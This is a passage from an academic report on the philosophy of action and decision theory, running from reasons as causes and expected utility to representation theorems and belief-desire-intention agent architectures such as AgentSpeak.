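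Another objection to treating reasons as causes is that causes require laws, while explanations that give reasons don't imply any. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that when we say someone acted because of a threat, we do not imply that he would do the same if the circumstances were repeated. Davidson accepted that causation requires laws, but denied that we have to know them or that they must mention reasons. We can see that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows will break which windows. Likewise, the laws behind an action may be about neurons rather than reasons.

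Opponents of the causal view still need their own account of "because", and Schumann offers one. If Peter volunteers for the army and says he did so out of patriotism, we can check whether he has acted like a patriot or like a greedy man before, and what he does later when he has to choose between his country and money. On this account, no one needs to look for a hidden cause. People usually do decide such questions this way, but the pattern is better understood as evidence about what moved Peter than as what it *means* for patriotism to have moved him. A usually greedy man may act from patriotism once, just as, in a case Davidson mentions, a man may boast from vanity only once. The causal view explains how this is possible. An entry on action in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes that view as still dominant.

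### Deviant causal chains

Davidson's causal condition excludes reasons that the agent had but did not act on, but it does not exclude accidents. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. They would have been his reasons if he had let go on purpose, but he let go by accident. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

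In other examples the causal chain goes wrong outside the agent's body. Daniel Bennett imagined a gunman who misses his victim, but whose shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. David Armstrong suggested that the chain of events must roughly match the agent's practical reasoning. The gunman's case fails this test because he planned to kill with a bullet. The climber's case passes it, because he believed that loosening his grip would rid him of the weight, and it did. His chain goes wrong earlier, between his attitudes and the movement of his hand. We could require that his attitudes first cause a further desire to loosen his hold, but that desire might unnerve him too. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to be the agent's reasons for it.

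Later philosophers tried to solve this problem by requiring that the agent control the movement. Christopher Peacocke proposed in 1979 that an intentional movement must depend in detail on what the agent intends. A climber who lets out rope on purpose will let out one metre if she intends one, and two if she intends two. The nervous climber's grip would have failed in the same way whatever length he had in mind. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that the agent must guide the movement while it happens. A driver coasting downhill is guiding the car even when she does nothing for a while, because she is ready to brake or steer.

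Both proposals give the right answer about the climber, but neither is a complete analysis. Suppose a neuroscientist reads a patient's intentions and makes the patient's limbs move to match. The movements depend in detail on the intentions, yet it is doubtful that the patient is acting. Guidance is also so close to intentional control that appealing to it may assume what the causal theory is supposed to explain. Davidson concluded that reasons are causes, but that we cannot define how they must cause an action without using the notion of intention.

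### Churchland's law and its escape clauses

Paul Churchland thought that everyday explanations of action rely on a law. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, states it in logical notation. In words, it is:

If an agent wants p to be true, believes that p is true if q is, and can make q true, then it will make q true unless it has conflicting desires or prefers another way to achieve p.

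This causal law has the same form as the invalid version of the practical syllogism, but it can still be true, because it describes what people with certain attitudes do, whether or not the content of the action follows from the contents of those attitudes. Churchland compares it with the law that a body of mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m, except that the psychological law relates propositions instead of numbers.

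The escape clauses are there because the law would otherwise be plainly false. A woman may want to stay dry and believe that an umbrella would keep her dry, but leave it at home because she wants her hands free or prefers to drive. In an earlier version, from 1970, Churchland turned the clauses into conditions. As Campbell (1993), in *Reasons, Causes, and Eliminative Materialism*, sets them out, a person does A because she wants a goal if and only if she does A and:

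1. she wants the goal;
2. she believes that A is a way to achieve it in the circumstances;
3. she knows of no other way that she likes as much or more;
4. no other want overrides this one;
5. she knows how to do A;
6. she is able to do A.

Davidson objected that we may have no way to tell that a want is overriding except by seeing that it overrides the person's other wants. He also thought that all the conditions could hold and the person still not act, because they might fail to put the want and the belief together. For example, a man who wants to post a letter may walk past a postbox he knows well because he is thinking about something else.

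If we say that the man did not really want to post the letter just then, and answer every counterexample in this way, the law becomes true by definition and can't be a discovery about people. Carvalho (1993), in *Paul M. Churchland*, reports that Churchland found it hard to imagine a counterexample, and was prepared to add "in the absence of deviating factors" if someone produced one. He denied that this made the law a definition. Physicists could not give up the conservation of mass-energy without wrecking much of modern physics, but it is still a claim about nature. By 1981 Churchland was arguing that the everyday theory of beliefs and desires might be false, since it explains almost nothing about sleep, memory, learning or mental illness.

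Hauser (1992), in *Act, Aim, and Unscientific Explanation*, argues that we hold the principle true in advance, not as an empirical law, so that we can hold people responsible for what they do. A borrower cannot tell the bank that he fully intends to repay, knows how to and is able to, but is an exception to the principle. If he does not repay, the bank will conclude that he did not intend to. We can still make predictions with the principle, because a loan officer can find evidence of a borrower's intentions before the money is due.

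Hauser describes well how people treat a single failure. But scientists protect their central principles in the same way, so the borrower's case does not show that everyday psychology as a whole could never turn out to be false. The escape clauses create a more immediate problem for anyone who attributes beliefs to a system, because a researcher who explains every failed prediction by a hidden conflicting desire can never be shown to be wrong. To avoid this, she has to find evidence of what else the system wants and can do that does not come from the action she is trying to explain.

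### Weakness of will

Sometimes a person wants the better option, believes it is open to her and still does something else. Davidson defines weakness of will as acting intentionally while believing that some available alternative would be better, all things considered. It need not involve pleasure. In his example, he is lying in bed after a hard day when he remembers that he has not brushed his teeth. He decides that, all things considered, it would be better to stay in bed, but the feeling that he ought to brush them is too strong, and he gets up. Weakness of will can also occur without a loss of control. J. L. Austin described calmly taking two portions of ice cream at a college dinner when there was one for each person.

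Davidson found these cases puzzling because he accepted three claims that seem inconsistent:

- If a person wants to do x more than y, and believes she is free to do either, then she will intentionally do x if she intentionally does either.
- If she judges that x would be better than y, she wants to do x more.
- People sometimes act intentionally against their better judgement.

His solution was to distinguish two kinds of judgement. A falling barometer makes rain likely, and a red sky at night makes it unlikely. These statements do not conflict, since each relates rain to one piece of evidence. In the same way, "all things considered, it is better to stay in bed" relates a verdict to the reasons the man has in mind. The man acts on an unconditional verdict, "it is better to get up". He can hold both without contradicting himself, but he is irrational because he acts on a verdict that his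 reasons, taken together, do not support.

The problem with this solution is that the man could apparently reach the unconditional verdict that staying in bed is better and still get up. If he can, the second claim is false, and a person's strongest motive need not be for what she judges best. Davidson allowed that the reason with the most causal force may not be the one the agent thinks best. According to Carvalho, Churchland thought weak-willed people were unable to carry out the deliberation that his third and fourth conditions require, but the man in bed deliberated without difficulty. So acting against a judgement does not by itself show that the person never made it.

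### Why intentions are a further state

In 1963 Davidson thought that a person's intention in acting was not a state, and that mentioning it only redescribed the action in terms of her reasons. He later gave this up because people can intend things they never begin to do, as when a man intends to build a squirrel house but never picks up a hammer. He then identified an intention with an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable.

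Michael Bratman argued that beliefs and desires are not enough to explain action. Suppose a man can stop at either of two bookshops on his way home, but not both, and finds them equally attractive. Once he picks one, he plans his route around it and stops thinking about the other. The beliefs and desires he started with do not explain this change, because he still judges the two stops equally desirable and his beliefs about the shops are the same.

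In another of Bratman's cases, someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. She knows the machines will shut down if she is about to hit both. Trying for both is sensible because it improves her chance of hitting one. But intending to hit each target would be irrational, since intentions have to fit together in a plan she believes she can carry out. The desire to hit a target can therefore guide her hand without being an intention to hit it.

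Someone who wants to reduce intentions to beliefs and desires can add further attitudes, such as the driver's belief that he will stop at the first shop and his desire to avoid deciding again. But if these attitudes make him keep to his choice and plan around it, they function as an intention. Bratman thought people need such states because they have limited time to deliberate and have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Programmers have since built software agents based on his account.

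### Testing whether a belief produced an action

The agent that booked an indoor table for a garden lunch had a forecast of rain in its context, but it might have booked that table anyway, perhaps because the table was first on the list. Then the forecast, like the exerciser's wish to lose weight, would be present but not the reason for the action. One way to check is to change only the forecast, from rain to sunshine, and see whether the booking changes. If it does, the forecast helped to produce the original booking.

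The climber example shows why this is not quite enough. The forecast has to affect the booking through its content, together with the agent's goal, so we can change the goal as well. If the host wants to try out a new awning in the rain, the same forecast should lead the agent to book a table outside. A state counts as a belief behind the action only if the system uses it in this way to produce the action. Finding the information inside the system shows only that it is there. The experiments described later in the report make similar changes to models' activations.

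If the booking stays the same, the agent may be carrying out a plan that it wrote in its memory file on Monday, when the forecast was different. In that case, Monday's forecast affected the booking, but the forecast in its context on Thursday did not.

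## Degrees of belief and expected utility

A weather forecast usually gives a chance of rain, such as 30 per cent, but the practical syllogism has no place for that number or for a second end. The woman with the umbrella wants to stay dry but also wants her hands free, and a separate syllogism for each end would lead her both to take the umbrella and to leave it at home. To decide, she needs to know how much each end matters to her, which "I want q" does not express. Churchland's law allows for such cases with the clause "unless it has conflicting desires", but it does not predict which desire the agent will act on.

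Decision theory puts numbers in place of both premises. A credence replaces the yes-or-no belief. A utility, which is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, replaces the want. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × u(a, s)

Here a is an action, and s is a state of the world that the agent does not control, such as rain. P(s) is her credence in s, and u(a, s) is the utility of the outcome if she does a in s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the orthodox view is that a rational agent prefers the option with the greatest expected utility, judged by her own credences and values.

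### The umbrella case in numbers

Suppose the woman minds a soaking a great deal and minds carrying an umbrella for nothing a little:

| | rain | dry |
|---|---|---|
| takes the umbrella | 0 | −2 |
| leaves it at home | −10 | 0 |

If her credence in rain is p, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of −2(1 − p), and leaving it has an expected utility of −10p. Taking it is better when −2(1 − p) > −10p, which simplifies to p > 1/6. At a credence of 0.3, the expected utilities are −1.4 with the umbrella and −3 without it, so she should take it even though she thinks it probably won't rain.

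The strength of her desires matters as much as her credence. If getting soaked had a utility of only −3, the threshold would rise from 1/6 to 2/5, so with a credence of 0.3 she should leave the umbrella at home.

The −2 therefore means that she is indifferent between carrying the umbrella for nothing and running a one-in-five risk of a soaking, since 0.2 × (−10) = −2. We could not infer this just from knowing that she ranks a useless umbrella below no trouble and above a soaking. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so she could add 10 to every utility, or double them all, without changing any of her preferences. For the same reason, we cannot compare her utilities with her neighbour's, and a soaking may be −10 for both of them but much worse for one.

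### The practical syllogism as a limiting case

If an agent cares about only one end, we can assign a utility of 1 to every outcome that includes it and 0 to every other outcome. The expected utility of an action is then the probability that it will achieve the end. If the agent is also certain what each action would lead to, every action has an expected utility of 1 or 0, and she should choose one whose expected utility is 1. This is the practical syllogism again, in which she wants q, believes that if she does p then q, and so does p.

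The formula also explains some of the difficulties with the syllogism. Two sufficient means to a single end both score 1, so an agent can rationally decline either of them. A necessary means belongs to every plan that scores 1. Kenny's logic allowed the plan of registering for the conference and throwing the laptop in the river. That plan scores the same as just registering if the laptop has no value, but lower if it has some. Further information can defeat the reasoning by changing the probabilities, as when the organisers cancel the conference, or the utilities, as when the conference clashes with a sister's wedding.

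### Recovering credences and utilities from preferences

So far we have used credences and utilities to work out what someone should prefer. Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey instead derived credences and utilities from preferences. Many economists think a preference is just a disposition to choose. Most philosophers think it is a judgement that one option is better than another, and that this judgement explains the choice.

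Ramsey described his method in 1926. He began with a proposition that the agent does not care about in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. If she is indifferent between getting a better prize on heads and a worse one on tails, and the same prizes the other way round, her credence in heads is 1/2. The coin can now measure her utilities, because an outcome that she ranks level with an even gamble between two others must lie halfway between them in value. Her utilities in turn measure her other credences. Suppose she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives her A if it rains and C if it does not. Then:

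P(rain) = (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C))

If A, B and C have utilities of 10, 3 and 0, her credence in rain is 0.3. Ramsey's axioms require, among other things, that her preferences are transitive, that there is a proposition like the one about the coin, and that there is always an outcome halfway in value between two others. Ramsey only sketched the proof.

Savage gave a full one in 1954. An act, in his theory, is any assignment of outcomes to states of the world. His axioms about the agent's preferences are, in words:

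- She can compare any two acts, and if she prefers a first act to a second and the second to a third, she prefers the first to the third.
- Her preference between two acts does not depend on what happens in states where both have the same outcome. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- She ranks outcomes in the same order whichever state is actual.
- If she would rather stake a prize on rain than on a coin landing heads, she would do so whatever the prize.
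- She is not indifferent between all acts.
- If she strictly prefers one act to another, she can divide the possible states so finely that changing the outcome in any one part would not reverse her preference.

Savage proved that if her preferences satisfy these axioms, there is exactly one probability function and one utility function (apart from the choice of zero and unit) for which she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Philosophers call this kind of result a representation theorem. It means that she can be described *as if* she had those credences and utilities and maximised expected utility.

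The usual defence of transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea would pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink she started with. The sure-thing principle is harder to defend. Maurice Allais devised choices like the following, in which someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets:

| | ticket 1 | tickets 2–34 | tickets 35–100 |
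|---|---|---|---|
| option 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| option 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| option 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| option 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer option 2 to option 1 because option 2's payoff is certain, but they prefer option 3 to option 4. These preferences violate the sure-thing principle, because the two options in each pair have the same payoff in the last column, and the two pairs are identical without that column. No utilities fit both preferences, because if we set the utility of $0 at zero, preferring option 2 requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and preferring option 3 requires it to be smaller.

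Savage's theory also requires preferences over acts that nobody could perform, such as one that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Jeffrey avoided these in 1965 by making propositions the objects of both belief and desire. The woman's options are then propositions that she can make true, such as "I take the umbrella". A proposition's value is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is if the proposition is true. His main axioms require the ranking of propositions to be complete, transitive and consistent with this averaging. For example, if A and B cannot both be true, "A or B" must rank between them unless they rank equally. Jeffrey's theory fits ordinary deliberation better than Savage's, but it does not guarantee that an agent's preferences determine a single probability function.

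### Different beliefs behind the same choices

Suppose an observer knows that the woman takes her umbrella, and somehow knows that its expected utility is −1.4 and that leaving it would be −3. Her credence in rain may be 0.3, as before. But it may also be 0.6, if we multiply her utilities for rain by 0.5 and her utilities for dry weather by 1.75:

| | original | rival |
|---|---|---|
| credence in rain | 0.3 | 0.6 |
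| utility of a soaking in the rain | −10 | −5 |
| utility of a useless umbrella in dry weather | −2 | −3.5 |
| expected utility with the umbrella | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| expected utility without it | −3 | −3 |

The multipliers, 0.3/0.6 and 0.7/0.4, are the old probabilities divided by the new ones. We can do the same with any credence function Q that gives nonzero probability to every state the agent considers possible, by replacing each u(a, s) with u(a, s) × P(s)/Q(s). Each product of a credence and a utility is then the same as before, so every action has the same expected utility.

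A bet would not settle the question. With a credence of 0.3, she will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, assuming that such small sums matter to her in proportion to their size. At that price she gains 70 cents if it rains and loses 30 if it stays dry, and 0.3 × 70 equals 0.7 × 30. The rival, with a credence of 0.6, will also pay up to 30 cents if money too is worth half as much to her in the rain and 1.75 times as much in dry weather, because 0.6 × 0.5 × 70 equals 0.4 × 1.75 × 30.

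Watching how she responds to evidence does not show which set of numbers is hers either. On the original numbers, she leaves the umbrella at home once her credence in rain falls below 1/6. On the rival numbers, the threshold is 7/17, or about 0.41. Suppose both versions of her update by the standard rules of probability and agree on how likely each piece of evidence is in rain and in dry weather. Then the evidence that lowers the original credence from 0.3 to 1/6 lowers the rival credence from 0.6 to 7/17, so both versions leave the umbrella at home on the same days. Inferring a language model's credences from its decisions, as some experiments described later do, raises the same problem.

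The rival has state-dependent utilities, meaning that the value she gives an outcome depends on the state of the world. If a garden sprinkler soaks her on a dry day, her utility is −17.5, compared with −5 for a soaking in the rain. In the original version, both soakings have a utility of −10. If the rival minded both soakings equally, some of her choices among Savage's much larger set of acts would differ from the original's. With state-dependent utilities, her preferences are the same as the original's, so Savage's axioms, which apply to preferences, do not exclude her. Savage gets a unique probability function only by requiring each outcome to have the same utility in every state.

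Real people often don't meet that requirement. Someone may have less use for money when seriously ill than when well, so we can't infer how likely she thinks illness is from what she will pay for insurance. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, note that the standard theorems cannot correctly represent people whose utilities vary in this way.

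In Jeffrey's theory, credences can vary even though nothing in the theory divides the world into states and outcomes. We can replace P and u with

P′(X) = P(X) × (c·u(X) + d) and u′(X) = (a·u(X) + b) / (c·u(X) + d)

for suitable constants a, b, c and d, and every proposition keeps its place in the ranking. For example, suppose a man gives a credence of 0.5 to the proposition that his offer on a house will succeed, and values success at 1 and failure at −1. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, his credence in success becomes 0.75, and the values become 2/3 and −2. He now thinks success more likely than failure, whereas before he thought them equally likely, but all his preferences are the same. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, cite a theorem that explains why this happens in general. If two probability functions on an infinite domain put all propositions in the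 same order of likelihood, they are the same function. Two different functions that fit someone's preferences must therefore disagree about which of some pair of propositions she thinks more likely.

The philosopher David Lewis argued that even a complete record of a person's evidence and choices would not determine her beliefs and desires. Elliott (2021) illustrates the argument with numbers in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*. The example uses three possibilities that would make no difference to anything a person ever experiences or does, such as three distributions of dust in a distant galaxy. If they have credences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and values of 3, 6 and 9, their weighted average value is 7. Credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0 with values of 7, 7 and 5 give the same average. The person's evidence and choices therefore can't show whether she thinks the third possibility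 is the most likely of the three or is certain that it is false.

Elliott argues that this is consistent with Savage's theorem. Savage starts from a ranking of all possible acts, which an observer could obtain only by finding out what the person would choose from any pair of options. The observer can find out only how she would behave if she had seen and heard different things, and such changes hardly ever leave her with exactly the two options he wants to compare. What counts as one of her options also depends on what she believes she can do. The observer therefore needs to know some of her beliefs before he can work out her preferences, but he was hoping to infer her beliefs from those preferences.

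### When the agent may be irrational

All these rival interpretations assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that without this assumption there are many more interpretations to choose from. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a reward function, a number for how good each action is in each situation, from a person's behaviour. They represented the person as a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all her biases and errors. They also assumed that the machine already has complete information about what she would do in every situation, so further observation could not help.

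Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the behaviour. For the woman with the umbrella, their simplest interpretations are that she wants nothing and takes the umbrella regardless, that she values taking it for its own sake, and that she hates taking it and always does what she hates most.

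A preference for simple explanations does not eliminate these interpretations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of an interpretation by the length of the shortest program that generates it. A program for each of the three odd interpretations needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself, which any correct interpretation also has to reproduce. They are therefore close to the simplest available, in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. A sensible interpretation can also be reversed. If the woman wants to be dry and plans well, we can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back. Under this interpretation, she wants to be soaked and systematically chooses the worst way to get what she wants. The two reversals add very little to the program, so a machine trying to help her cannot use simplicity to decide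 whether she wants to be dry or soaked.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible interpretations are more complex than the odd ones, because they have to specify exactly how strong each human bias is. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must already share such assumptions. The result concerns rewards and planning and does not treat beliefs separately. But if the planner can contain any error, it can contain any false belief, so an observer who assumes nothing about rationality cannot identify the person's beliefs either.

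### Whether "as if" beliefs are beliefs

Even if an agent's preferences fitted only one pair of credences and utilities, she might not have those credences and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg point out that a cash machine can be represented as a tireless human teller without being one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, is hit on the head and acquires the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty while keeping his own preferences. He is now confident that a certain plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, but he still prefers to keep her safe. Savage's theorem would assign him the credences and utilities he had before the blow.

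Inferring what is in a person's mind from the representation requires the further assumption that the two match. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this assumption is unsupported if it is meant as an empirical claim. Real people often violate the axioms, as in Allais's choices, and many will drive across town to save $10 on groceries but not to save $10 on a computer. If the match is true by definition, so that "credence" means the number the theorem assigns, then most people have no credences, because their preferences do not satisfy the axioms. The few who do have credences maximise expected utility automatically, so decision theory could not be used to advise anyone.

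Lyle Zynda raised a related problem in 2000. The preferences that fit a probability function also fit functions that break the laws of probability, if we combine those functions with some rule other than maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg give the example of replacing each credence p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2. This turns 0.5 into 0 and 0.9 into 8, but keeps the credences in the same order. Zynda concluded that only the features shared by all the fitting representations are real. On this view, the woman may really think rain less likely than dry weather, but there is no further fact that her credence is 0.3.

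Meacham and Weisberg reply that this discards too much. We could no longer say that she thinks one thing *much* more likely than another, or that she is more confident of rain than her neighbour is. Such differences seem to have effects. People decide immediately whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on a certain politician being an alien, but they would have to think about which of two politicians is more likely to be an alien.

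Ramsey moved away from reading the theory as psychology. In a 1929 postscript, published as *Probability and Partial Belief*, he treated the laws of probability as a condition of consistency on the theory that people maximise expected utility. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) favours starting with credences that aim at the truth and deriving from them what an agent should prefer.

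Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour as rational. They can agree that fitting the choices is not enough, and use simplicity and charity to decide between the interpretations that fit. Lewis's principle of charity favours attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived this person's life. The woman has just read a forecast of a 30 per cent chance of rain, from a service that is usually right, and nothing in her life would make a dollar worth three and a half times as much to her on dry days. A credence of 0.3 with steady values is therefore a better interpretation than 0.6 with values that change with the weather. Charity also excludes the interpretation on which she longs to be soaked and always fails.

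This reply works well for the umbrella, but the observer needs a view of what is reasonable, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that she cannot derive one from the agent's behaviour alone. Lewis thought that charity would narrow the interpretations enough but, as Elliott notes, gave little argument for this.

Interpretationists disagree about whether the Holmes case is possible. Some would say it is not, because nothing makes it true that Holmes wants Irene Adler in danger if he still acts in every way to protect her. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this assumes the link between preferences and beliefs that is in dispute. Lewis's theory allows the case, because he held that a brain state is a certain belief if it *typically* plays that belief's role. Holmes could have Moriarty's beliefs if his brain were in a state that usually leads people to act as Moriarty does, even though it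 does not lead Holmes to.

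## Programs built on explicit beliefs and goals

A programmer who builds an agent can choose its beliefs and desires and write them into the program, whereas an observer has to infer those of the woman with the umbrella from what she does. Researchers in artificial intelligence have worked on such designs since the late 1950s, using the belief-desire model to produce actions as well as explain them.

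### McCarthy's advice taker

*Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) proposed an early design called the advice taker. McCarthy wanted to instruct a program the way people mostly instruct one another, by describing a situation instead of giving a list of commands. The program would store these descriptions as sentences in a formal language and deduce consequences from them. It would probably need only one rule of inference, which combined modus ponens with replacing variables with particular names. The program would carry out any command it deduced.

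In McCarthy's example, a man sitting at his desk at home wants to go to the airport. The program has sentences about where things are, such as at(I, desk) and at(car, home), and rules about when one can walk or drive between two places. The goal is a sentence too: want(at(I, airport)). The premise that leads to action is, in words:

If an agent wants w and is in situation x, where it can bring about w by doing y and then z, it should do y.

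The program works out that walking to the car and then driving would get the man to the airport, so it deduces do(go(desk, car, walking)).

Unlike the usual practical syllogism, this argument is valid, because McCarthy added a conditional linking desire and ability to action. The program applies modus ponens to it. Carroll's Tortoise could accept all these sentences without acting, but the advice taker acts because it has a procedure that carries out any command it deduces.

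When McCarthy presented the paper, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that "Walk from your desk to your car!" could not possibly follow from the premises, since a taxi might be cheaper or the man might decide to cancel his flight. McCarthy replied that the logic was supposed to be faultless but that nobody could guarantee the premises. The premise about what to do is doubtful because, if the program were also given the premise that phoning for a taxi would get the man to the airport, it would deduce commands both to phone for a taxi and to walk to the car.

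Bar-Hillel also asked how a machine with millions of stored facts would find the few it needed. McCarthy planned to file facts under the goals they serve, so that a program trying to get somewhere would find the rules about walking and driving. He also expected the program to derive much of what it knew instead of storing it all. For example, a county with 100 places has 4,950 pairs, and nobody remembers a separate sentence for each pair saying that one can drive between them.

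### Newell's principle of rationality

Allen Newell, another founder of artificial intelligence research, proposed a "principle of rationality" in *The Knowledge Level* (1981), which states that an agent selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. This principle links knowledge to action without specifying any method of deduction. Engineers already described the same computer at several levels, such as electrical circuits, logic gates and programs. Newell added a "knowledge level" above the program, at which one describes a system only by its goals, its possible actions and what it knows.

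By "selects" Newell meant that the action joins a set of candidates. Driving to the airport and taking a taxi both join the set. If the man also wants to save money, and only driving serves both goals, only driving remains. Preferences and expected utilities can extend the principle further, but Newell argued that no extension will always determine what an agent does. His example was a Frank Stockton story in which a princess signals to her lover which of two doors to open. One door hides a tiger, and the other hides her beautiful rival, whom he would have to marry. Even if we knew everything the princess knew, we could not tell which door she chose.

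Newell defined knowledge as whatever we can ascribe to an agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle of rationality, which says that an agent chooses actions it knows will lead to its goals. A good chess player can work out indefinitely many facts about a position if they matter to her next move, so no finite list of stored sentences contains everything she knows about it. Newell concluded that knowledge requires processes as well as stored data. His definition also implies that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, but a student who has just read a set of axioms doesn't know every theorem that follows from them. Newell accepted this because he regarded the knowledge level as an approximation that is useful for predictions such as that a person can find her own bedroom.

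### Intention as choice with commitment

Newell's principle leaves open how long an agent should keep to a choice. Bratman had argued that people need intentions because they cannot deliberate all the time, and Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, expressed his idea in logic. Their central notion is the persistent goal, which Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out formally. In words, an agent has a persistent goal that p if:

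- she has chosen that p will be true later;
- she believes that p is not true now;
- she will not give up this choice until she believes either that p is true or that it never will be.

An agent intends to do something if she has a persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing she was about to do it. Because of the belief condition, she cannot fulfil an intention by doing the thing unwittingly.

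Munindar Singh pointed out in 1992 that this definition has odd consequences. Suppose a watchman has just rung an alarm and wants to ring it again. He can have a persistent goal only if he believes it is not yet true. He correctly believes he has just rung the alarm, so he cannot intend to ring it again. Creel and colleagues solve this by linking each intended action to an outcome. The watchman rings again to warn the people now in earshot, whom the first ring did not warn. Singh also showed that in Cohen and Levesque's theory some persistent goals must come true even if the agent does nothing about them. Creel and colleagues avoid this by assuming that agents do not put off acting forever.

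### The side-effect problem

*Cohen and Levesque*, an overview from 1994, lists seven requirements for intentions that the two researchers took from Bratman. One is that agents need not intend all the side effects they expect. A woman who intends to have a tooth filled may be certain that it will hurt, but she does not intend to be in pain. Another is that agents keep track of whether their intentions succeed and tend to try again if they fail. The woman will go back to the dentist if the filling falls out, but not if the treatment turns out to be painless.

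Building a logic that respects this difference is surprisingly hard. Logicians often model attitudes with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. The woman believes whatever is true in all the worlds she considers possible, and intends whatever is true in all the worlds that fit her intentions. It seems natural to require that the second set of worlds fall within the first. But a filling brings pain in every world she considers possible, so every world that fits her intentions contains pain as well as a filling. The logic then implies that she intends both.

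Cohen and Levesque's solution relies on persistence. If the woman came to believe that the filling would be painless, she could stop choosing pain before she had felt any, so pain is not a persistent goal of hers. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, object that this does not help if she will always believe that fillings hurt. In their logic, belief, goal and intention are separate basic attitudes, each with its own set of worlds. A world is a tree whose branches are the courses of action open to the agent. Every world she considers possible must have a matching goal world that contains some or all of its branches, which prevents her from adopting goals she thinks unachievable. But there can also be goal worlds that match nothing she considers possible, and in one of these the filling may be painless. The same holds for intentions, so she can intend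 the filling without intending the pain, and still use her belief about the pain when she decides to take a painkiller with her.

Rao and Georgeff's logic stops intentions from spreading to side effects, but it does not distinguish side effects from necessary means. Suppose the woman also believes that she cannot have the filling without visiting the dentist. The logic treats the visit just like the pain, so it allows her to intend the filling without intending the visit. Broome's instrumental requirement would count that as irrational if the visit is up to her now.

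### The BDI interpreter

A BDI architecture stores beliefs, desires and intentions separately. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) explain the need for stored intentions using OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. OASIS had one software agent for each arriving aircraft and others for shared tasks, such as working out the landing order. The wind could change while an agent was calculating or while the aircraft were following its instructions. Classical decision theory would require the agent to recalculate the order after every change, while a conventional program would carry out its first answer without revising it. The OASIS agent kept to its landing order until it believed that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could not land on time.

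In Rao and Georgeff's account, a blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops an intention when it believes success is impossible. An open-minded agent will also drop an intention when it no longer has the corresponding goal.

The interpreter, which is the program that runs the agent, repeats a cycle. Here are its steps, in slightly more detail than in Rao and Georgeff's listing:

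1. Generate options by finding plans that suit the latest events and the agent's beliefs.
2. Filter out options that conflict with existing intentions.
3. Select a plan and add it to the intentions.
4. Execute the next action.
5. Perceive what has happened.
6. Revise the beliefs.
7. Reconsider, dropping intentions that the agent believes it has achieved or cannot achieve.

Programmers write the plans in advance. In AgentSpeak(L), a language that Anand Rao published in 1996, each plan is a rule with a triggering event, a context condition and a body. A rule for a delivery robot might look like this:

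```
+!deliver(P, Room) : holding(P) & open(C) & leads_to(C, Room)
    <- go_to(C); go_along(C, Room); put_down(P).
```

"+!" marks the arrival of a new goal, and capitalized words are variables. The context condition comes after the colon and the body after the arrow. When the robot acquires the goal of delivering parcel P to a room, it searches its beliefs for an open corridor C that leads there. If it finds one and believes it is holding P, it can go to C, follow it to the room and put P down.

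Suppose the robot is holding parcel 7 and believes that corridors A and B are both open and both lead to room 12:

| step | cycle 1 | cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| generate options | new goal: deliver parcel 7 to room 12; the rule fits A and B | same goal, still unmet; the rule fits only B |
| filter | no conflicts | no conflicts |
| select | plan through A | plan through B |
| execute | goes to A | goes to B |
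| perceive | sees a barrier across A | sees nothing new |
| revise beliefs | deletes "A is open" | no change |
| reconsider | drops the plan through A but keeps the goal | keeps the plan through B |

The example assumes that the interpreter rechecks the context condition at the end of each cycle. Basic AgentSpeak(L) checks it only when choosing a plan, so the programmer would need another rule for when a corridor closes.

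### Bold and cautious agents

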